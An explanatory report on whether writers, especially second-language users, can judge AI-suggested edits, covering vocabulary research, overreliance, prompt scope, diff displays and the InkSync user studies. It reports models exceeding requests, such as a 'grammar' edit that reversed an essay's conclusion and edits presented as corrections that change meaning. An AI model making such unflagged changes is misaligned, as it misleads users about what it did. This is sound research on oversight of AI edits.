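# How well people can judge AI-suggested edits beyond their own language skill

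## What it takes to judge an edit

An AI-suggested edit is a change to a text that is generated by a machine and that a person can accept or reject. Grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools, chatbots and machine translation systems produce such edits, which range from a single comma to a full translation. Many people use these tools because they could not have written the result themselves, but they still have to decide whether it is right.

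Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, interviewed a second-language writer who had trouble judging suggested edits. He gave the example of "apply for leave", a suggestion he doubted. He knew that "leave" could refer to a vacation, but people also leave their jobs, and he worried that his boss would think he was quitting. The phrase is ordinary English for what he wanted to say. He could not tell, because he did not know how an English-speaking reader would take it, which was much of what he needed help with.

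### Corrections, rewordings and translations

How hard it is to judge an edit depends on what the judge has to know. A correction fixes something that breaks a rule of the language. If a checker changes "she depend on" to "she depends on", people who know the rule can confirm the change, and others can look the rule up.

A rewording replaces one grammatically correct phrase with another, so the writer can't use grammar rules to decide which is better. If "I want to know when you will pay" becomes "I was wondering when we could expect payment", the writer has to sense how polite and how impatient each version sounds, and how the particular recipient will take it.

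The direct way to check whether a translation matches the original is to read both, which requires knowing two languages. In this report, translation counts as the extreme case of an AI-suggested edit because the machine replaces the whole text, leaving no familiar words.

Software can label an edit as a grammar correction when it also changes the meaning. For example, a checker might insert "a" into "few students passed the exam" and present it as fixing a missing article. This turns a complaint into a report of modest success. A writer who accepts the edit as a matter of grammar changes her claim without noticing.

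The basic difficulty with leaving the decision to the user is that people often ask for edits because they lack the skill needed to reject a bad one. Kruger and Dunning (1999) made this argument about skills in general in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, using grammar as their example. They reasoned that whatever enables someone to write a grammatical sentence also enables them to recognise one. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-item test in which each item showed a sentence with one part underlined. The students either left that part alone or chose one of four rewordings, which is close to what a writing assistant requires of its user. The lowest-scoring quarter got 9.2 items right on average but believed they had got 12.9.

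Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning asked the weakest and the strongest students to grade five other people's tests. The strong students' grades correlated much better with the true scores (.66 on average, against .37 for the weak students). The groups were small, at 19 and 17 people, but the result makes sense, because a student who thinks a wrong answer is right will also mark it right on someone else's test.

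Later research has challenged the part of their argument about self-knowledge. An article in Scientific American described a science test on which students rated their own answer to each question. Of those who scored in the bottom quarter, only 16.5% significantly overestimated themselves, and nearly 80% judged their ability fairly accurately. So a writer may know that she lacks the skill to judge an edit, as the man with "apply for leave" did. Knowing this can lead her to check a dictionary or ask a colleague, but it doesn't tell her which suggestion is wrong.

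### Recognising more than one can produce

A good counterargument is that people understand far more of a language than they can produce, so a writer may rightly choose a phrase she could never have written. Someone who would not have come up with "at your earliest convenience" may have read it in a hundred emails and know where it belongs. On this view, it makes sense for the AI to suggest the phrase and the writer to recognise whether it fits.

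Research on second-language vocabulary supports the premise. Linguists distinguish receptive knowledge (understanding a word when reading or listening) from productive knowledge (being able to use it in speech or writing). They draw a related line between recognising the right answer among several options and recalling it from memory. González-Fernández (2025), in *How Is Vocabulary Learnt?*, tested 314 Chinese- and Spanish-speaking learners of English on 20 words in both ways. Recognition came out ahead for every type of knowledge she measured:

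| Type of knowledge | Recall from memory | Recognition among options |
|---|---|---|
| The word's main meaning | 53% | 81% |
| Collocations (which words go together, as in "peak season") | 59% | 78% |
| The word's several meanings | 50% | 68% |
| Derived forms (such as "employ", "employment") | 52% | 64% |

The collocation task fits the reply especially well. Learners supplied the right partner word 59% of the time without any options, and chose it 78% of the time when given four candidates. A paraphrasing tool also gives its user candidates to choose from.

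The size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. Schmitt's *Size and Depth of Vocabulary Knowledge* reviewed estimates of how much of a learner's receptive vocabulary is also productive. They ranged from 16% to 92%, with several studies between one-half and three-quarters. The gap is wider for rarer words. In one comparison of learners in Israel and Canada, recognition beat recall by 7 to 16 percentage points at the level of the 2,000 most common word families, and by more than 50 points at the 10,000 level. Webb (2008), in *Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Sizes of L2 Learners*, found the same widening when he scored answers strictly, but most of the gap disappeared when he gave credit for partial knowledge of a word, such as a near-miss spelling. For the many learners who nearly know a word already, a spelling suggestion is one of the safest kinds of machine help, because they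 need only recognise the correct form.

Still, choosing on a vocabulary test is easier than judging an edit, because the test guarantees that a right answer is present. A writing tool may offer four paraphrases that are all wrong. In González-Fernández's battery, the multiple-meanings task comes closest to accepting and rejecting edits. Learners saw five sentences containing the same word, three with real uses and two with invented ones, and had to pick out the real ones. They averaged 68%. The man with "apply for leave" was missing this kind of knowledge of a word's different meanings.

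Schmitt's account of why reading is easier than writing points to another problem. A reader can often understand a word with only a rough link between its form and its meaning, because the writer has already chosen a word that fits. To use the word, a writer also has to know its collocations (the words it usually appears with) and its register (how formal it is and where it fits). People learn these late, mostly through massive exposure to the language. Someone reviewing an AI-suggested edit needs this knowledge too, because she is deciding whether to use the phrase in her own text. She may understand the phrase fully without realizing that it sounds curt.

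So the reply is strongest for spelling and for phrases the writer has come across many times. It is weaker for tone and rare words, where the writer knows least and a suggestion is most useful. It does not apply to someone reviewing a translation into a language she cannot read.

Many studies describe their participants by their level on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a Council of Europe scale that runs from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (mastery). Each skill is rated separately, so the same person may read at B2 and write at B1, which is an example of the receptive advantage. The scale's overall descriptions first include recognising implicit meaning at C1, and separating finer shades of meaning at C2. A B1 writer who asks a tool to make her email more tactful is therefore asking for a change that she would be expected to judge reliably only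 two or three levels higher.

### Fluency and adequacy

An edit can fail in fluency or in adequacy, and one failure is much easier to see than the other. Fluency is how natural and well formed a text is, whatever it says. Adequacy is how fully an edited or translated text keeps the meaning of the original. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how museum visitors rely on flawed translations, uses both terms, which date back to work on translation quality in the early 1990s.

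In an invented example, a shopkeeper drafts a notice in her second language: "We not accept goods back if seal is broke." A tool suggests "We cannot accept returns unless the seal is broken." The suggestion is fluent, but it reverses her policy, so customers may now return opened goods and must keep sealed ones. Changing "unless" to "if" would have made the edit faithful. Her draft has poor fluency but full adequacy, because any customer would have understood it.

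A reader can spot a fluency error from the new text alone. One of the translations that Xiao and colleagues used turns the Spanish for "string instrument" into "bristle instrument", which sounds odd even to someone who hasn't seen the Spanish. Another turns a sentence about stepping on letters and signs from many languages into "Write letters and signs of many languages". The English contains little sign of this mistake, so a reader has to check the Spanish to find it.

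The shopkeeper used the tool to make her English more fluent, and she can see that it did. But a smooth sentence doesn't prompt her to check whether its meaning has changed. She has one advantage over the reader of a translation, which is that she knows what she meant. She can use that knowledge only if she understands how "unless" changes the meaning of a sentence when it follows "cannot".

### Relying too much and too little

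A sound suggestion is an edit that a reviewer should accept, and a flawed suggestion is one that a reviewer should reject. Accepting a flawed suggestion is overreliance, and rejecting a sound one is under-reliance. Older research on automation called these errors "misuse" and "disuse", terms that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley. The paper also stresses that overreliance is typically unintentional.

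Appropriate reliance means accepting sound advice and rejecting flawed advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, draws on a stricter definition, under which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on the difference. The ability to tell them apart matters a good deal for language tools. If 18 of 20 suggestions are sound, a writer who accepts all 20 makes 18 right decisions without judging anything, and both flawed suggestions end up in her text.

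Rejecting a good suggestion and accepting a bad one are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues for worrying more about overreliance. A community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Similarly, a writer who rejects a good rewording keeps her own sentence, which may be clumsy but says what she meant.

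The argument applies less well to the other kinds of edit. Under-reliance can leave a real error in a job application or a contract when someone rejects a sound correction. If they reject a sound translation, the reader may get no text at all, and the full value of the message is then lost.

### What accepting an edit commits a person to

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, the machine advises, and the human makes the final decision and answers for it. Writing tools work the same way. A user who accepts an edit becomes the author of the change, and readers will normally treat it as hers. For example, customers can hold the shopkeeper to the word "unless" if she accepts it.

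Institutions and European law build on the same idea. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations must label AI-generated or manipulated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. For reviewed text to be exempt, a person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility for publishing it, according to the Act's wording as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

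That exchange makes sense only if the reviewer could have found the errors, but the Act sets no level of skill for reviewers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a draft of the Commission's guidelines required someone with relevant expertise to review the text's content, and ruled out a grammar check or cursory sign-off as sufficient. Subject expertise would not be enough for a public notice in a language the reviewer reads poorly, because she could know all the housing rules it describes and still miss an "unless".

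## Asking for edits small enough to check

The request for an edit largely determines how much there will be to review. Suppose a tenant drafts this message in her second language: "Heating not work since Monday. Please send someone." The table gives invented examples of what different requests might produce.

| Request | Possible result | What the tenant has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Make minimal edits | "Heating not working since Monday. Please send someone." | One verb form, and whether errors remain |
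| Fix the grammar | "The heating has not worked since Monday. Please send someone." | The tense and the added "the" |
| Improve it | "The heating has been unreliable since Monday, so I would appreciate a visit." | Tone, emphasis and word choice |
| Expand it | "The heating has not worked since Monday. I will withhold rent until you repair it." | A threat she never made |

The expanded version could do the most harm, but it may also be the easiest to catch, because she knows whether she meant to withhold rent. "Unreliable" is harder to catch because the sentence is polite and grammatically correct, but it would lead the landlord to think that the heating sometimes works.

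### How far a request moves the text

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared requests like these on one set of essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the piece. The researchers gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to three large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots): GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked for five kinds of revision: general, minimal, grammar, completion (finishing the essay from its first paragraph) and expansion. They could then compare each model's changes with the student's own revision, which started from the same draft and comments.

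The researchers used sentence embeddings to measure how much a revision changed an essay. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and the program is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The numbers work like coordinates, so each essay becomes a point, and revising it moves the point. The researchers then reduced the coordinates to the two dimensions along which the essays differed most, so that each revision became an arrow on a flat map, running from the original essay to the revised one.

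The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. All three models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a part of the map with no human-written essays. Completion and expansion produced the longest arrows, but the researchers had asked for new content in those tasks.

Embeddings give only a rough idea of meaning, because they mix topic, wording and style. A long arrow shows that the text as a whole has changed, but not which claim changed, or whether any did. The meaning can also change when the arrow is short. Adding "not" to one sentence of an essay leaves nearly all of its vocabulary in place, so the embedding may hardly move. The shopkeeper's "unless" could reverse her returns policy and still produce a short arrow.

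The paper's result for "minimal" edits also needs a correction. The paper describes this condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The minimal revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62 on a measure of how much the choice of words changed, where 0 means no change, while the students' own revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the wording less (0.48) when the prompt simply said to revise the essay. The "minimal" revisions also contained 31 to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts, which removed much of the first person. These results are a good reason to be wary of the word "rewrite" in a prompt, but they don't show what happens when a model is asked for minimal edits.

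The grammar prompt did ask for grammar edits, but the size of the changes depended on what else the models received. Given only the essay, they moved it by 0.010 to 0.013 on average. Given the expert's comments too, Gemini moved it by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini by 0.042, about three times as far. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models were asked to fix the grammar but also given advice on improving the argument. A student who pastes in her teacher's notes and asks for a grammar check makes the same mixed request.

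### A grammar edit that changed the conclusion

At the end of one of the essays, the student wrote of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Neither sentence contained a grammatical error. When asked to revise the passage for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

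In the student's version, the disadvantages weigh at least as much as the advantages, but the edit reversed the comparison. The new sentence makes little sense, since a country would hardly be unready for something whose advantages outweighed its drawbacks. The edit also dropped "perhaps", which made a tentative judgement firm, and added an "until" clause, which changed the question from whether America should have these cars to when. The model also inserted a claim that tension would last until production costs fell, which was not in the student's passage.

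A second-language writer could easily miss the swap, because "drawbacks" and "benefits" look like more formal words for "cons" and "perks", the kind of change people expect from a writing tool. Tracked changes would mark the words, but she would still have to work out which word belongs on each side of "outweigh".

The appendix contains a milder case. A student had concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit weakened this to "likely" and "in the near term", and added a recommendation to continue testing. The student's own revision added several passages about hacking and technical faults but left the closing paragraph unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples rather than a count, so the rate for grammar edits is unknown.

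In their second experiment, they recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot they could ask for anything, including the whole essay. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all. They reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. The researchers counted the other 27 as heavy users. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among the 45 people without a chatbot.

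The study randomly assigned access to a chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The 69% therefore mixes the model's effect with differences between the people. The heavy users' own ratings are more useful here. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, yet were about as satisfied with them. All were native speakers who could easily read every sentence, so people may accept a change even when they are able to notice it.

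### What human proofreaders leave alone

Some rewriting might be unavoidable when a draft is full of errors, as learners' drafts often are. Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025) tested this in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, using 656 essays by 328 college students from ten Asian countries and regions, whose English ranged from A2 to B2. Professional proofreaders had already corrected every essay. The researchers had three models proofread the same drafts and measured how each version differed from the original.

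| Average change from the draft | Human proofreaders | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words in the essay | +0.6 | +20.0 | +16.7 | +16.8 |
| Adjectives attached to nouns, per 10,000 words | +18 | +138 | +127 | +205 |
| Clauses, per 10,000 words | +16 | +134 | +99 | +179 |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives, per 10,000 words | +58 | +152 | +103 | +214 |
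| How strongly neighbouring words belong together (index) | +0.35 | +0.65 | +0.62 | +0.60 |

The proofreaders made a statistically reliable difference only in the last two rows. They fixed word combinations and otherwise left the student's vocabulary alone. The models improved the combinations more, but they also introduced 17 to 20 new words per essay on balance, with little change in length.

Part of the gap comes from the instructions. The proofreaders were told not to rewrite, add content or reorganise, but the models' prompt did not include this restriction. Human editing also varies a lot. In a 2018 study by Nigel Harwood, cited by Sung and colleagues, 14 proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to the same student essay, and some introduced new errors.

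Still, learners are badly placed to judge the kind of additions the models made. One edit changed "I often can smell" to "I often catch a whiff", which makes the smell fainter and more fleeting. A student at A2 or B1 may never have seen "whiff". In another essay, "the social problem" became "a significant social problem", so the student now appears to have judged how serious the problem is. Sung and colleagues also found that the models' versions partly hid the difference between weaker and stronger writers. The weakest writers, who were least able to check the text, therefore ended up with versions furthest above their own level.

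In scientific prose, models changed vocabulary in the opposite direction. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model-revised text had more complex syntax and denser content, but less varied and more familiar vocabulary. A plausible explanation for both results is that models asked to "improve" a text move it towards their usual style, which would make a learner's vocabulary richer and a scientist's plainer.

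Switching to another chatbot might not help much. The three models in the learner study changed the essays in similar ways, although two of them were small and closely related, and all three are now old.

### What a request for minimal edits gives up

When a general request brings many optional changes, the obvious remedy is to ask for fewer. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested whether models comply. They gave seven models 4,384 sentences, mostly by learners of English, for which human annotators had already written corrections. One prompt was to fix all grammar and spelling errors. Another was to make minimal, precise edits without rewriting, paraphrasing or changing the style.

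They scored the results by precision (the share of a model's changes that matched the annotators' corrections) and recall (the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made). For one of the strongest models, the minimal prompt raised precision from 58% to 70% but lowered recall from 51% to 31%. The table converts these scores, and those for a third prompt, into numbers of edits for a text with 100 errors.

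| Prompt | Errors fixed | Errors left | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| Minimal edits only | 31 | 69 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with eight worked examples | 41 | 59 | 21 |

The minimal prompt removed about two-thirds of the unrequested changes, but 13 remained even though the prompt explicitly banned them. It also left in place 20 real errors that the plain request would have fixed. Recall fell for every model, by between 6 and 22 points. These numbers overstate the faults somewhat, because a sentence often has more than one good correction, and a sound edit that the annotators didn't choose counts as an "other change".

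Whether the trade is worth making depends on whether a wrong change or a missed error does more harm. Researchers who build tests for grammar correction usually give precision more weight because, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, they consider a wrong change worse. That seems right for most messages, since a writer's own clumsy sentence usually still says what she meant. But someone who asked for help because she can't see her errors won't find the extra 20 by herself. For a job application, she might sensibly prefer the longer list of edits and get someone to go through it with her.

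Asking only for corrections also rules out help with phrases that are grammatical but sound odd. In the learner essays, the models' large gains in word combinations came from freer editing. A writer who refuses all rewording protects her meaning but may still sound foreign. She could ask for rewordings after the corrections, so that she doesn't have to judge grammar and tone in the same edit.

Eight examples of a faulty sentence with its light correction recovered about half of the fixes in the table that were lost with the strict prompt, and a user could write or collect a few of her own. Karpo and Chernodub also found that models changed fewer words when they received several sentences at once instead of one at a time. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method that runs the same correction several times and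 keeps only the edits on which the runs agree. Anyone can do a rough version by asking twice. This filters out one-off edits, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

The choice of model also matters, at least in programming, where researchers can measure unnecessary edits more exactly. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on broken programs for which the smallest possible fix was known. GPT-5.5, on its high setting, produced programs that passed the tests 82% of the time, but it made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer can rerun the tests after an oversized edit, but there is no comparable check for an essay or a letter.

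### Long documents and repeated edits

Errors can build up when a person asks for one edit after another and reads only the final result. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this with 19 models and real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and subtitles. To detect damage without having people check every result, they used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. For example, they told a model to split an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the final ledger matched the original. The researchers wrote software for each field to compare the final document with the original. The recipe version ignored a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalised a change to 800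 g.

After two edits, the three best models still scored between 94 and 97 out of 100. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro was down to 81, Claude Opus 4.6 to 73 and GPT-5.4 to 72. The average for all 19 models was about 50.

About 80% of the total loss came from single rounds in which a model lost 10 points or more, often after several almost perfect rounds. A reviewer who checks only the first few edits closely could therefore miss nearly all of the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. An author may notice a missing paragraph more easily than a wrong figure, which leaves no gap in the text.

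Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Giving models tools for reading files and running code didn't help, although the researchers tried only a basic setup.

These tasks, which involved sorting, splitting and converting whole documents, were much harder than proofreading. Laban and colleagues found that such restructuring caused more damage than local changes did. Current models probably do better, since the newest one tested dates from March 2026 and scores had been rising quickly, from 15 for GPT-4o to 72 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The results are still a reason to work on one passage at a time and to compare the latest version with the first draft, since an error from the third round may look like part of the original by the tenth.

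### Steering a translation with limited English

A translation can't be a small edit, but a user who knows some of the target language can still correct it or mark the parts she doubts. Xiao, Hancock and colleagues compared these options in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025). They paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States, who rated their English as middling, with 45 native English speakers who knew about local housing. Each pair chatted by text for 30 minutes about which of two homes would suit an imaginary family. The immigrants wrote in Mandarin and saw a machine translation before sending it.

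One group could only mark each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner also saw. Another could edit the English, and the last could edit it with the help of two AI-written paraphrases.

| Average result | Marking | Editing | Editing with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Topics raised per pair | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
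| Immigrants' follow-up messages per topic | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement on the family's priorities (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The immigrants felt more in control when they could edit, and the pairs covered more topics, but the immigrants followed up less on each one. When both partners ranked the family's priorities at the end, their rankings matched much less closely than in the marking group. The paraphrases made little difference to the sense of control, although they supplied 63% of the words that people in that group changed.

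Xiao and colleagues suggest that editing in a weak language took attention away from the conversation. This fits with vocabulary tests, where people recognize words more easily than they recall them, since marking a translation requires only recognition. However, participants didn't report a heavier workload when editing, which counts somewhat against the explanation. The marks may also have helped directly, because a thumbs-down gave the native speaker a reason to doubt a sentence. An edited message carried no such warning, even if the edit had made it worse.

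The exact numbers are uncertain because each group had only 15 pairs, and the researchers didn't measure whether the edits improved the English. They propose that people save editing for moments when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, and they suggest that software could flag those moments. Otherwise, a user with limited English may do better to tell her reader which sentences she isn't sure of.

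## Seeing every change: tracked changes and other review displays

A reviewer can judge an edit only if she notices it. Word processors mark edits as tracked changes, which show each edit against the original text and let her accept or reject it separately. Word strikes through deleted text, underlines added text, and gives each author's changes their own colour, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*.

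Word can record each change as a person types with tracking on. A chatbot that returns a whole new sentence leaves no such record, so a program has to compare the two versions to find what changed.

### How a program finds the changes

One standard method finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the old version into the new one. That number is the Levenshtein distance, named after Vladimir Levenshtein, who published the idea in 1966. It can count characters or whole words.

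*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an experimental text editor that uses the word-level version. InkSync can work with any large language model, and the researchers tested it with GPT-4. One of the paper's examples corrects "Lets plan a trip too Paris." to "Let's plan a trip to Paris." The calculation for this sentence fits in a small grid, with the old words down the side and the new words along the top.

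| | (start) | Let's | plan | a | trip | to | Paris. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| plan | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| trip | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| too | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris. | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the old words down to that row into the new words up to that column. To fill a cell, the program looks at three neighbours. Coming from the cell above means deleting the old word, which adds 1. Coming from the left means inserting the new word, which also adds 1. Coming diagonally from the upper left means keeping the word if the two match, which adds nothing, or substituting one for the other, which adds 1. The cell takes the smallest of the three totals:

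D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ], where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't.

"Lets" and "Let's" differ, so the cell where they meet holds 1. The next three words match, so the 1 carries down the diagonal. Substituting "to" for "too" raises it to 2, and "Paris." matches, so the bottom right corner gives a distance of 2. The program then traces back from that corner through the steps that produced the total and finds two substitutions and four words to keep. InkSync displays a substitution as the old word in red, crossed out, followed by the new word in green.

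The shortest list of edits is not always the most informative. In the shopkeeper's notice, "We not accept goods back if seal is broke" became "We cannot accept returns unless the seal is broken". Both sentences have nine words, and four of them match. The alignment with the fewest edits pairs the other five in order: "not" with "cannot", "goods" with "returns", "back" with "unless", "if" with "the", and "broke" with "broken". Pairing "if" with "unless" would make more sense to a reader, but it takes six edits, because the program would also have to delete "back" and insert "the". The display therefore shows "goods back if" replaced by "returns unless the", and the change from "if" to "unless", which reversed her policy, looks like part of a tidier phrase.

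Long rewrites make this much worse. When a tool turned the tenant's "Heating not work since Monday. Please send someone." into "The heating has been unreliable since Monday, so I would appreciate a visit", it left almost no words to match. If the program counts capitals and punctuation as part of a word, the only match is "since", and the display mixes seven crossed-out words with twelve new ones. The tenant would do better to read the two messages one above the other. Moved text causes similar trouble because the method has no operation for moving. A sentence moved to another paragraph appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other, and if one word in it also changed, the display doesn't mark that word separately.

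Laban and colleagues dealt with this by instructing the model to suggest several small edits instead of rewriting a paragraph. They also included a few surrounding words with each edit, so that the reader would see "trip too to Paris" and not just "too to". InkSync never showed two competing edits for the same words. Smaller edits make the display easier to read, which is another reason to ask for them.

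### Three ways to present an edit

AI tools present their edits in three main ways, and each leaves the reviewer with different work.

| Design | To find a change | To undo a change |
|---|---|---|
| A chat reply containing a new draft | Compare the drafts by eye, or run them through a comparison tool | Copy the old wording back from the earlier draft, if she kept it |
| Tracked changes inside the document | Step from one marked change to the next | Reject that change |
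| Direct replacement, with a version history | Reread the text, or open an earlier version and compare | Undo the latest steps, or return to an earlier version |

One advantage of a chat reply is that the document doesn't change until the writer copies something into it. But comparing two drafts is tedious, and pasting in the whole new one is easy. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 office workers in the United States in 2023, of whom about 80% used chatbots for editing. When the chatbot returned a new version, 86% worked its suggestions into their own draft by hand, and 17% copied the new version verbatim. The figures overlap because respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Most were professionals working in English, but a writer who can't tell which changes are improvements has less reason to pick through them.

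She can turn a chat reply into something like tracked changes by saving both drafts and comparing them with software. Google Docs has a "Compare documents" tool, which has supported Word files since 16 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*.

Direct replacement keeps the document pleasantly clean but hides what changed. Undoing a single edit is also clumsy. The undo command works backwards from the latest step, so reaching the second of ten edits means first undoing the eight that followed it. Going back to an earlier version also removes every good edit made since then.

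### What InkSync added

InkSync asked the model for a list of edits in a fixed format instead of a new draft. Each entry had to quote some words from the document, give their replacement, and set a "new information" flag to 0 or 1. The editor discarded any entry whose quoted words did not appear exactly in the document. The model therefore had to identify every passage it changed, which it doesn't have to do when it rewrites a whole text.

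The flag is based on the observation that a model may be unable to detect that a fact it invented is false, but may still detect that the fact wasn't in the writer's draft. An edit that corrects "Lets" gets a 0, and one that recommends a restaurant gets a 1. To test the flag, the researchers drew 200 edits from the more than 12,000 the model had suggested during their studies, half with each flag. They judged each edit without seeing its flag and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them.

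InkSync used the flag in three stages, which the paper calls Warn, Verify and Audit:

- Warn: the menu for accepting an edit displays a notice that the edit contains new, unverified information.
- Verify: the user can click a button to get a list of suggested web searches, and then label the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure.
- Audit: a separate view of the finished document highlights every passage that came from the model, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't. The author or someone else can check the passages there and label them.

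The flag was designed for facts and would help little with meaning. The model was instructed to use 0 for spelling corrections and for rephrasing something already in the document. If it had classified "unless" as a rephrasing of the shopkeeper's policy, it would have marked the word with a 0, and no warning would have appeared.

### The two user studies

The first study, by Laban and colleagues, compared six interfaces using data from 52 people, who each used three of them for about five minutes each. Their task was to edit a travel agency's sales email so that it sounded professional and suited a particular customer and destination. The drafts contained errors such as "Dont miss out" and phrases such as "wanna go on a vacation".

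| Interface | Errors and informal phrases left | Tailored recommendations added | "Suggestions are easy to integrate" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | – |
| Chat with ordinary replies | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Chat with edits in the document | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| AI comments and paraphrases for selected text | 12.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Automatic checkers for typos and tone | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
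| All the in-document tools | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The two chat interfaces differed mainly in how the edits appeared, so comparing them helps show the effect of the display. People found suggestions much easier to integrate when the edits appeared in the document, and they worked faster. People with ordinary chat replies edited more slowly than any other group, including the one with no AI. But the emails written with in-document edits were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The large drop in errors came from the automatic checkers, which looked for problems without being prompted. In this study, a better display saved people effort, but there is little evidence that it improved their decisions.

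Even so, of 200 edited documents, 28% contained a minor factual error and 12% a major one. (The paper's figures for participants and sessions imply only 156 documents, so these percentages are best treated as approximate.) One email recommended a zoo that had closed in 2017, and another suggested a bike tour for someone with limited mobility. Major errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails that people wrote with a conversational tool and in 6% of the rest. Coloured text does not reveal these errors, because a recommendation to visit a zoo looks the same whether or not the zoo is open.

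The second study tested the three stages with 35 people. The researchers secretly told the model to put subtle factual errors into about half of its suggestions, and chose destinations that Americans were less likely to know: Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. Participants edited one email without warnings and another with the Warn and Verify stages switched on. They then had five minutes to audit an email that already contained accepted suggestions, some of them wrong.

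On average, people accepted 2.3 of the 3.0 inaccurate suggestions they received without the warnings, and 1.7 of 3.1 with them. The share they did not accept rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted, but that number fell by only about a quarter. If everyone did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, practice may also explain some of the gain, because participants could have learned during the first email that the model was unreliable.

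Auditing helped more. When people edited with the warnings on and someone then audited the result, the two steps together caught 73% of the inaccurate edits. This implies the auditors found roughly half of the errors that the editors had let through. However, the 73% doesn't show how often people rejected accurate suggestions, because an auditor who marked every passage "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

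Even with a warning, suggested searches and a second look, participants left about a quarter of the errors in place, and these errors were of a kind that is fairly easy to check. Participants spent 44 seconds on a typical check, because a web search can often show whether a place exists. It is harder to find out by searching whether a sentence sounds rude or has lost a shade of meaning. The participants were also mainly English speakers working in English, so they could at least understand each claim before checking it.

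### How current products show edits

InkSync was a prototype from 2023. The main word processors now have their own AI editing, and they differ in whether the user sees marked edits or finished text.

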